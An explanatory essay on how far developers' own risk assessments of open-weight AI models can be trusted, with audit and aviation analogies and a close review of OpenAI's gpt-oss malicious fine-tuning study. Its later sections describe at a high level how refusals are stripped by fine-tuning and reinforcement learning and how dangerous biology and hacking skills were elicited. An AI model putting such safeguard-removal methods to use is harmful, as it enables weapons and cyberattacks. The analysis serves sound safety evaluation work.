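# Can developers' own risk assessments be trusted before they release open-weight AI models?

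## What a developer assesses before publishing a model's weights

A large AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model does its task well, and they hold almost everything the model has learned. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions. Others publish the weights online, where anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and change it. These are open-weight models, which people often call "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the two terms because most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that restrict use.

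Before publishing a model's weights, a developer usually checks whether the model could help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. When a developer runs its own assessment, it chooses the methods and tests and draws the conclusions. The main cases here are OpenAI, Meta and Google. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Meta built much of its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama series and plans to publish the weights of a newer model, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Google keeps its leading Gemini models closed but publishes the weights of a separate family, Gemma.

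### What publication changes

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its machines, so it can filter questions and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and repair faults. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot undo that release. Hugging Face could take the files down, which would deter casual users, but existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on.

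*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional". A company that keeps a model closed can publish its weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them afterwards.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. Someone who runs it on a private computer sends no data back, so the developer can't spot a pattern of abuse or trace it to a user. Licence terms are a weak substitute for monitoring. Meta restricted access to its first LLaMA model in March 2023, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites that release to show how hard such limits are to enforce.

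A developer also assesses the model's safeguards. Some are outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions, and a user who has the weights can run the model without the filter. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. These can be removed by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts so that it drafts in the house style. Fine-tuning on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers teaches a model to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but when other teams attacked the defences added after initial training, the best held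 for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data works better. Even so, overcoming the defences of a model that resists thousands of steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars if the attacker can find suitable training data.

Researchers have also removed safeguards from hosted models by using the online fine-tuning services that some companies offer customers. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating closed release as the safe option. But the host can still respond once it notices the problem.

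The assessment before release matters much more for an open-weight model because it is the last check the company controls. A company that hosts its model can correct a mistake later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls on developers of open-weight models to run the usual tests for closed models and additional ones, since attackers can fine-tune the models they download. The people harmed by a mistake may also live far from the company that made it, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

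### The steps of an assessment

Companies describe their procedures in different words, but the steps are essentially the same seven: name the threats, choose the version of the model to test, elicit its abilities, choose baselines, compare the results with a threshold, decide, and publish a report. The developer makes choices at every step, and many of them can change the conclusion.

An assessment covers only the dangers on the developer's list. OpenAI's safety policy lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Google's policy also includes harmful manipulation, and Meta added loss of control over AI systems in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*. How broadly each danger is defined also matters. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers group different threats under "cybersecurity", although finding software flaws and writing malicious programs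 need separate analyses.

The developer must also decide what kind of attacker to assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found little agreement on this. For biological threats, OpenAI refers to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and Meta's descriptions range from small groups with little skill to well-funded teams of experts. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an attacker. The choice affects the measured risk, because a test that allows the model five tries at a task will understate the danger from an attacker who has the resources for a hundred.

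Next the developer chooses whether to test the model as the public will receive it, with its refusals in place, or a version that no longer refuses, or one with extra training in a dangerous subject. A model that declines every question scores zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, however much it has learned, as the released gpt-oss did on one biology test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's own study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier assessments of Gemma and Llama for testing only the released version. A tampering evaluation tests a model whose weights the tester has altered, as a downloader could alter them. In OpenAI's form of this evaluation, called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), the company trains its own model to be as harmful as possible.

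Testing any version of the model requires elicitation, which is the effort to get the model to show what it can do through prompting, tools or further training. For example, a tester who gives the model a web browser and keeps the best of ten answers puts more effort into elicitation than one who types the question once. The developer decides how much time and money to spend on this. Weak elicitation lowers the model's scores, and low scores permit release.

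It also decides what kind of test to run. Zhang describes three. Automated tests give the model fixed questions or tasks. One from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists about practical laboratory know-how. Such tests are easy to repeat but miss the back-and-forth of a real attempt at misuse. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and look for weaknesses. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. In one such trial, published in March 2026, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Red-teaming and uplift trials come closer to real use, but their results depend heavily on who takes part and how long they get. A red team can miss weaknesses that exist, especially if it has little time or limited access to the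 model.

A score of 60 per cent on a biology test might be alarming or trivial, depending on how well a trained biologist, or a model that anyone could download last year, does on the same test. The developer chooses these baselines, and that choice determines whether it measures marginal or absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If three downloadable models can already explain how to grow a certain bacterium, a fourth that explains it equally well adds almost no risk. Absolute risk is the total risk from a model of a given ability, whatever else is available, so by this measure the fourth model is as dangerous as it would have been had it come first.

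Kapoor and colleagues gave an early full account of how to assess marginal risk. The analyst names a threat, establishes how large it already is and what defences exist, and then asks how much open models add to it, how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and which assumptions the estimate rests on. The researchers worked through two examples. In February 2024, they judged that open models, then much weaker than today's, added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They found that the added risk was considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts produce them and had already caused harm. A marginal analysis therefore does not automatically favour release. It also requires a lot of evidence, and six of the seven earlier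 misuse studies that the researchers checked against their scheme were incomplete.

The developer then compares its results with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires safeguards or forbids release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* set its high and moderate thresholds by how far a model helps someone carry out a particular threat. Aviation and nuclear regulators use explicit numerical limits, but AI companies' policies mostly describe thresholds in words, so someone at the company has to judge whether a set of test scores amounts to "meaningful help".

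A threshold that suits a hosted model may also be too high for an open-weight one. Tse and colleagues argue for a lower threshold for open-weight models because a host can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and restricted access. A developer that publishes weights can do neither, so it cannot keep skilled attackers out while letting everyone else in. One capable team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for people who lack the skill to remove them.

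After assessing a model, a company can offer it only as a hosted service, give the weights to approved researchers first, or widen access in stages. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026. By the company's own account, security partners examined the model under controlled conditions, wider access followed, and the weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Before the release of Muse Spark, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta meant to keep some pieces of its new models proprietary and to make sure that the open versions added no new levels of safety risk. OpenAI describes its own decision as "holistic", based on test results, threat models and available safeguards. This approach leaves room for good judgment, but it could also support almost any conclusion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no established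 mechanism exists for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Finally, the developer writes a report, usually a "model card" or "system card", that accompanies the release and describes the model, the tests and the results. The developer decides how much to include, within any limits set by law. There are good reasons to omit some details. Full instructions for making a model dangerous would help attackers, so OpenAI only outlined its malicious fine-tuning and did not release the resulting weights. But Zhang notes that such omissions make it hard for anyone else to check the quality of the work or compare it with another company's.

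### What the developer stands to gain and lose

A company that publishes a model's weights loses some sales, and it generally does not receive the user feedback and logs that help a host improve its product. In return, other firms and researchers adopt the model, build on it, and adapt it to their languages and trades, which makes the developer better known.

Open release also puts pressure on competitors. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, which Fortune interpreted as a jab at OpenAI and Anthropic. He also presented open release as an answer to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models have come close to the best American ones, and asked the US government for support.

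If a released model causes serious harm, the developer can lose public trust, customers and court cases, and it cannot limit the damage by withdrawing the model. The developer's share of the legal risk is uncertain because the law has not settled who is responsible for an open-weight model that someone else has modified for a harmful purpose.

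## How much a report of low risk should change an outsider's mind

A company's report that a new model poses little risk is credible to the extent that it would have come out differently if the model had been dangerous. The company's sincerity isn't enough, because sincere people can run weak tests. If a model scores zero on a test because it refuses every question, for example, the score is no evidence either way, since a dangerous model that refused every question would also score zero.

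### A worked example

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns this idea into a calculation. It needs three numbers: how likely the outsider thought it was, before reading the report, that the model is dangerous (the prior); how often dangerous models get a reassuring report; and how often safe models get one. The result is the probability that the model is dangerous given the report (the posterior). Write D for a model that exceeds the danger threshold, S for one that does not, and R for a report of low risk. Then

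P(D | R) = P(R | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(R | D) × P(D) + P(R | S) × P(S)]

where P(D | R) means "the probability of D, given R". The term that matters most here is P(R | D), the rate of false reassurance.

In this invented example, 100 of 400 models exceed the threshold, so the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 25 per cent. Developers correctly report 95 per cent of the 300 safe models as safe, which makes 285 reassuring reports. The rate of false reassurance, meaning the share of the 100 dangerous models that developers report as safe, determines how many more reassuring reports there are.

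| Rate of false reassurance | Dangerous models reported safe | All models reported safe | Chance that a model reported safe is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 305 | about 7% |
| 60% | 60 | 345 | about 17% |
| 95% | 95 | 380 | 25% |

In the first row, the report removes most of the outsider's worry, and in the second, about a third. In the last row, it does not change the outsider's worry because dangerous and safe models pass equally often.

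People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how strong the report is as evidence. If the rate of false reassurance is 60 per cent, the report should lower an outsider's estimate of the risk only a little, from 50 per cent to about 39, or from 5 per cent to about 3.

Nobody publishes this rate, and a developer's past reports don't reveal it unless someone has checked which of the models were dangerous. An outsider has to estimate it from the developer's methods and from other industries where someone did check.

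### How the rate rises without anyone lying

Suppose thorough testing would expose 80 of the 100 dangerous models in the earlier example. The numbers are still invented, but each step below is an ordinary choice that a developer could defend.

Testers first have to decide when to stop elicitation, since there is always another prompt or another week of training to try. They are probably more likely to look for a mistake in the test after an alarming score than after a low one. If they stop early and miss another 20 dangerous models, the rate of false reassurance rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

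The developer then picks a baseline. If the worry is that novices will get help with a known virus, comparing the model with professional virologists can mislead, because a model could fall well short of the professionals and still help a novice a great deal. Comparison with an existing open-weight model can also mislead, since it measures only marginal risk and the older model may itself be above the threshold. If convenient comparisons lead developers to report 15 more models as low risk, the rate is 55 per cent.

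Finally, when a score is borderline and the launch date is close, a reasonable person can read a threshold such as "meaningful help" generously. This lets another 15 models pass, and the rate reaches 70 per cent. Every number in every report is still accurate, but the chance that a model reported safe is dangerous has risen from about 7 per cent to about 20 per cent, compared with the outsider's initial estimate of 25 per cent.

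Auditors who check only whether the developer was honest would find nothing wrong here. They would also have to ask what steps the developer could have taken to find a danger but did not.

### Evidence from other industries

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, researchers measured something close to the rate of false reassurance. Plants with high pollution potential there must submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, auditors needed certification, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

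Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator on 473 plants, changing the rules for a randomly chosen half. These plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fee depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. Late in that year the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors with an independent measurement.

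Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for particulates, an air pollutant, exceeded the legal limit. When the measurements were repeated, 59 per cent exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. The researchers concluded that auditors had made up numbers.

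Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The published figures also allow a rough calculation like the one in the example above, assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit. Auditors passed about 65 per cent of the readings that were truly over the limit under the old rules, and about 14 per cent under the new ones. A report of compliance should therefore have lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance that a reading was over the limit from 44 per cent to 34 under the old rules, and from about 39 per cent to 8 under the new ones.

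Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so it is hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest auditors. Plants also responded to the new rules by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, although the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it doesn't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but they had not randomised its timing. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other sectors.

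The Gujarat findings apply only partly to AI. The conflict of interest is at least as strong, because a developer that assesses its own model is both the auditor and the firm being audited. Even where it invites outside reviewers, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, it picks them. But the remedy would be harder to copy. Particulates have a legal limit and a standard instrument, so a second team can repeat the reading and expect much the same answer. No standard instrument measures how much a model helps a would-be bioterrorist, so two competent teams could honestly disagree, which makes it difficult to pay anyone for accuracy. The 65 per cent found in Gujarat is evidence that formal safeguards can leave the rate very high when the firm under examination controls the auditor's income. It can't be used as an estimate for AI companies, because the Gujarat auditors seem to have fabricated data outright.

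Drug research is closer to AI in one respect, because even careful studies can be biased. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if 50 in every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first ratio and low for the second.

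The reviewers then looked for the cause using the standard checklist for flawed trials, but didn't find it. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to groups or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). However, their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence the outcome, according to the reviewers, including the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin". Most of these have a counterpart in an AI assessment. For example, an AI developer can choose a convenient baseline, much as a drug company can choose a weak rival treatment for comparison.

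These ratios don't measure how often company-sponsored trials gave false reassurance, because nobody knows which products truly worked. Companies may also mainly sponsor trials of products they already expect to succeed, which would produce some of the gap without any bias. Cochrane, however, interprets the pattern as evidence of bias.

A more important difference is the incentive to test carefully. A drug company that wants a favourable efficacy result has to show that its drug works, and sloppy measurement tends to hide a real effect, so the company has a reason to run the trial well. An AI developer that wants to release a model hopes to find no serious risk, and a careless test makes that result more likely. The search for side effects is a closer medical parallel, but the review includes only four papers on it, and the evidence is of very low quality. The ratio of 1.37, with an interval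 from 0.64 to 2.93, is compatible with a large bias or with none.

In both of these cases outsiders received a distorted report, but in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, important facts never left the company. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, wrong readings from a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017 and had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf.

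The FAA at first considered 35 of the 93 parts of the certification plan suitable for delegation, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), written by a panel the transportation secretary appointed. The FAA delegated a larger share as it became more confident in the design. By 2016 the delegated share had reached 87 per cent, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

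Boeing had relevant evidence early. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by its Democratic staff, found no evidence that any of the four authorised employees who knew of this result told the FAA. In 2016 an authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing, but not with the FAA, about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes. In a company survey that year, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

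The committee's staff concede that not all of this broke the rules. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's authorised staff were independent enough. Whistleblowers have told the Senate Commerce Committee that the risk of undue pressure continues.

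The Special Committee, by contrast, judged the certification system effective and cited the record of US airlines, whose deaths per 100 million passengers fell from 80.9 in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Its brief was to collect information, not to find fault, so it unsurprisingly found less fault than the House investigators did. Still, its figures are a good reason not to read too much into one disaster. People study the 737 MAX because it crashed, so the case can't show how often delegation fails. But the safety record also reflects inspections, pilot training and corrections after accidents, so we can't credit it to delegation alone.

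In deciding what to examine, the FAA relied heavily on what Boeing told it early in the process, and Boeing did not present MCAS as an important new function. Someone who reads an AI developer's system card depends even more on what the developer chose to mention. The FAA could also keep some of the work for itself, and it grounded the fleet after the second crash, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Unlike airline passengers, outsiders can run their own tests on an open-weight model, though only once it is public.

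### The case for self-assessment

An independent evaluator would not necessarily judge the risk better than the developer, because independence helps only if the evaluator has good enough access to the model. The developer's staff know what went into the training data and how the model behaved at each stage. They also have the computing power to retrain it, as OpenAI did when it deliberately trained gpt-oss to be harmful. An independent team with two weeks and only chat access has no stake in the release, but it may elicit much less of what the model can do. In the example, an unbiased outsider who misses 70 of the 100 dangerous models is a worse guide than a biased developer who misses 40.

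The Boeing case also supports this point. Boeing employees noticed the dangers of MCAS years before the crashes, but the company's assessment still failed because their finding didn't reach the FAA or change the design enough.

Before releasing the weights, a developer can also act on what it finds, for instance by filtering the training data and retraining the model. It has some reason to do so, because a disaster would harm the developer too.

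Developers sometimes report against their own interest. Under Bayes' rule, such reports carry a lot of weight, even when they come from a developer whose reassurances are weak evidence. At the earlier 60 per cent rate of false reassurance, 40 of the 100 dangerous models get an alarming report. A company that wants to release its models will seldom raise a false alarm, so suppose that only 3 of the 300 safe models get such a report. Then 40 of the 43 alarming reports, or about 93 per cent, are correct. Similarly, auditors in Gujarat under the old rules still reported about 17 per cent of readings as over the limit. The regulator had good reason to believe those readings, because an auditor paid by the plant had little to gain by inventing a violation.

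This argument depends on the admission being against the company's interests. An AI company may profit from hints that its model is dangerously capable, because they could attract customers and investors. A report that leads the company to postpone a release or keep the weights private is much harder to explain as advertising. It would also give outsiders some direct evidence about how often the company gives false reassurance, since at least one model it wanted to publish would have failed its own tests.

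## Fine-tuning a model for harm before release: OpenAI's gpt-oss study

One of OpenAI's biology tests asks for long written answers about the five stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. The published version of gpt-oss scores zero because it refuses to answer. Before publishing the model, OpenAI trained a copy to be as harmful as possible, and that copy scored above the level of human experts, which OpenAI puts at about 20 per cent.

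Assessing only the published version therefore misses the main threat, which is someone who downloads the model and changes it. Such a person could remove the model's refusals and also train it to be better at biology or hacking. Extra training can make a model more dangerous even without bad intent. For example, a security firm that trains gpt-oss to find flaws in its clients' software also makes it better at finding flaws to exploit. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight model has to cover a reasonable range of such changes.

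Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI removed the refusals of gpt-oss-120b and tried to raise its dangerous abilities. OpenAI published their study with the weights on 5 August 2025, and it later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The researchers used a nearly finished version of the model, which they say had similar abilities to the final one.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The attacker in the study has technical expertise, a good system for training models, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This restriction makes sense because anyone who could wouldn't need OpenAI's model.

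Money alone doesn't distinguish the two, though. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, the run would cost an attacker about 4.2 million dollars, also a seven-figure sum. The main obstacles would be the expertise, the data and the cost of the experiments that come before a successful run.

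This attacker is much more capable than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, and they think this helps estimate the upper limit of what novices could gain. That is true only if the novice doesn't have a model that a more skilled group has already modified.

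The study also leaves out anyone with more resources than the assumed attacker. Its methods were reviewed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR (2025) gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI treated this as out of scope. The omission is serious because a start-up with an ordinary commercial purpose could well have more money and better biological data than a terrorist group, and would have no reason to hide its work.

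### Removing the refusals

The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers, a scoring system rewards the ones the trainer wants, and the model becomes more likely to give similar answers. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. After training, the model refused nearly 0 per cent of unsafe requests, while its results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held up. If the training had damaged the model's general ability, all the later tests would have understated the danger.

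Few specialists would have found this surprising, since people had already removed the refusals of many other open-weight models. OpenAI itself routinely makes versions of its hosted models that don't refuse, for testing. An outsider can treat it as settled that the refusals in gpt-oss offer almost no protection against a capable attacker. Removing them also meant that a low score in the tests that followed could no longer be the result of the model refusing to answer.

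### Training for biology

Next, the researchers trained the model on biology while it used a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing raises scores on such tests considerably. They used public biology questions, private ones OpenAI had built with specialists, and extra material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where the model was furthest behind human experts.

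OpenAI's four main biology tests compare the model with people who have doctorates in relevant fields. The table combines details from the paper and the model card.

| Test | What it asks | Human score | Number of experts | gpt-oss after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biological risk | Written answers on the five stages of an attack | about 20% | not given | higher |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 63% for a strong expert; 80% for the experts' most common answers | not given | between the two |
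| ProtocolQA | 108 short-answer questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert; 54% for the higher comparison | 19 | lower than both |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 short-answer questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | 12 | lower |

A "strong expert" here is one at the 80th percentile, who does better than about four-fifths of the group.

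The model did well on written knowledge and badly on practical troubleshooting, so the reassuring evidence on biology comes almost entirely from the last two tests. Both compare the model with very few people. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is roughly the score of the third-best person, and on a test with 52 questions each answer is worth almost two points. A slightly different group of scientists could have changed the 80th-percentile score by several points. OpenAI also describes the 54 per cent on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile in the paper but as the experts' consensus in the model card. Neither problem overturns the result, because the model was also below the median expert on ProtocolQA and, in the researchers' words, "far short" of experts at finding errors in procedures.

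The other main comparison is with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High capability. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse. In the paper, the harmful version of gpt-oss scores one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 scores higher on tacit knowledge too. Wallace and colleagues explain that the card used the final version of gpt-oss, so the figures are not exactly comparable, and a one-point difference is well within the noise of such tests.

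SecureBio provided four further tests. One covers knowledge needed to work with particular human pathogens, and another has 200 questions on basic methods in molecular biology. The third uses the 101 questions from SecureBio's virology test that don't require images, since gpt-oss can't process images. The last has 70 open questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, the harmful version of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 (a Chinese open-weight model) with a browser.

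This is less reassuring than the paper's abstract, which states without qualification that the model "underperforms" o3. That is true on OpenAI's own tests but not on the average of SecureBio's. SecureBio also did a wider assessment, which included experts probing the model by hand, and OpenAI reports that SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

The comparison also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. If o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, a slightly weaker model could be too. One AI safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, guessed in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* that there was a 35 per cent chance that o3 would turn out to have met the High threshold for biological and similar weapons, and about a 25 per cent chance for gpt-oss.

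Wallace and colleagues report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, so the specialised training contributed fairly little. An attacker could therefore get most of the benefit without a million-dollar budget. The study's estimate is good if gpt-oss was already close to the most it could do, but the specialised data may instead have been too limited to teach it much. The researchers also had the model answer the same questions many times and took the most common answer, which didn't help.

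### Whether it helped to leave out biology data

OpenAI had also filtered harmful material, especially on dangerous biology, out of gpt-oss's original training data. It cut several biology datasets by about half.

To test whether the cut had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model with similar general abilities but no such cut. They gave o4-mini the same training against refusals and expected it to do better on biology. The two models performed about equally well, so halving the data seems to have had little effect. The researchers suggest one benefit of this result is that an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology texts might not gain much quickly.

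That suggestion calls for caution because the comparison involves two different models, and some other difference between them could have hidden an effect of the cut. A model may also learn nearly as much from half of a large collection of biology texts as from all of it, particularly when the texts repeat one another. The result is weak evidence about removing a dangerous subject completely, so it doesn't contradict the better results that other researchers have had with thorough filtering. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might make the model more capable by training it on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, but they did not test this.

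### Training for hacking

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Some of the challenges were at school or university level, and others had no rating. The model could use standard hacking tools and a web browser. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions and saw no sign of cheating. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

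In that test, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least one of 12 attempts. The specially trained copy of gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The copy scored three percentage points lower than o3.

OpenAI also tested models on five simulated computer networks, four of which it rated easy and one medium. These tests are closer to a real attack because the model has to find a weakness, exploit it and use what it gains to reach the next target. No model, including o3, completed any of them unaided. There is no measured human score, but the researchers expect a security professional could complete all five.

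The paper and the model card conflict on how the models performed with hints. According to the paper, all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies that at least one then succeeded. OpenAI states in the model card that no model could solve any scenario "unaided or with hints". The two documents report tests of slightly different versions of gpt-oss, but both statements cover all the models, so the version difference doesn't easily explain the contradiction.

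It would be useful to know which is right, because a hint in these tests is a rough plan of the attack, and a skilled attacker could write one. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to get more work done. A model that can carry out their plans may be valuable to them even if it can't come up with its own.

The study gives several reasons why the training achieved so little. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser wasn't much help, because the trained copy didn't use it 74 per cent of the time and found helpful information with it only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools, and gave up too early on approaches that were working.

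The researchers then trained the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3. They also had it propose several next steps and choose the best. Neither method improved the score by more than four points, and neither would have brought the model up to the level of o3.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also simply try again. To estimate how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges, the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

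share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α (alpha) reflects how much the attempts differ. If α is 1, every attempt is independent, and with an invented p of 5 per cent, the share solved would reach 75 per cent after about 27 attempts. If α is 0.5, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and reaching the same share would take about 730 attempts. For gpt-oss, the estimate was 367 attempts.

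As the example shows, the answer depends heavily on α, and 367 attempts is far more than the 12 in the main test. The researchers call their method naive. The true number is probably in the hundreds, but the method can't support a more precise estimate.

Whether needing hundreds of attempts would deter an attacker depends on the kind of attack. On a live network, each failure could alert the defenders, and Wallace and colleagues think this would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden. They accept that a well-resourced group could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching publicly available code for flaws.

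### How close the study comes to a worst case

A test like this can't establish the "worst-case" risks in the study's title. It shows that a model can do at least as well as it did after OpenAI's training, but someone else might get better results from it. OpenAI acknowledges this about its hacking tests in the model card, where it calls the results likely lower bounds. To decide whether to release a model, though, the company needs to know the most an attacker could achieve, which may be more than it measured.

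Wallace and colleagues acknowledge possible shortcomings in their study. Their training sets were fairly small and left out important skills. The hacking set, for instance, had plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers have had better results with software that tracks a model's progress and divides the work among several copies. This limit is especially important for hacking, because such software might correct faults like poor time management and giving up too early.

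OpenAI also did not do any further pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and reinforcement learning is probably better at improving how a model uses what it knows than at teaching it new facts. An attacker who trained the model on a good collection of specialised texts might therefore succeed where OpenAI's method did not.

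Most of the tests also use harmless tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. A question about a mistake in an ordinary laboratory procedure tests a skill that a weapon-maker would need, but nobody knows exactly how scores on such questions relate to the ability to carry out a real attack. The researchers also note that ease of running or fine-tuning a model may matter to attackers, as well as test scores. gpt-oss-120b, for instance, fits on a single high-end chip.

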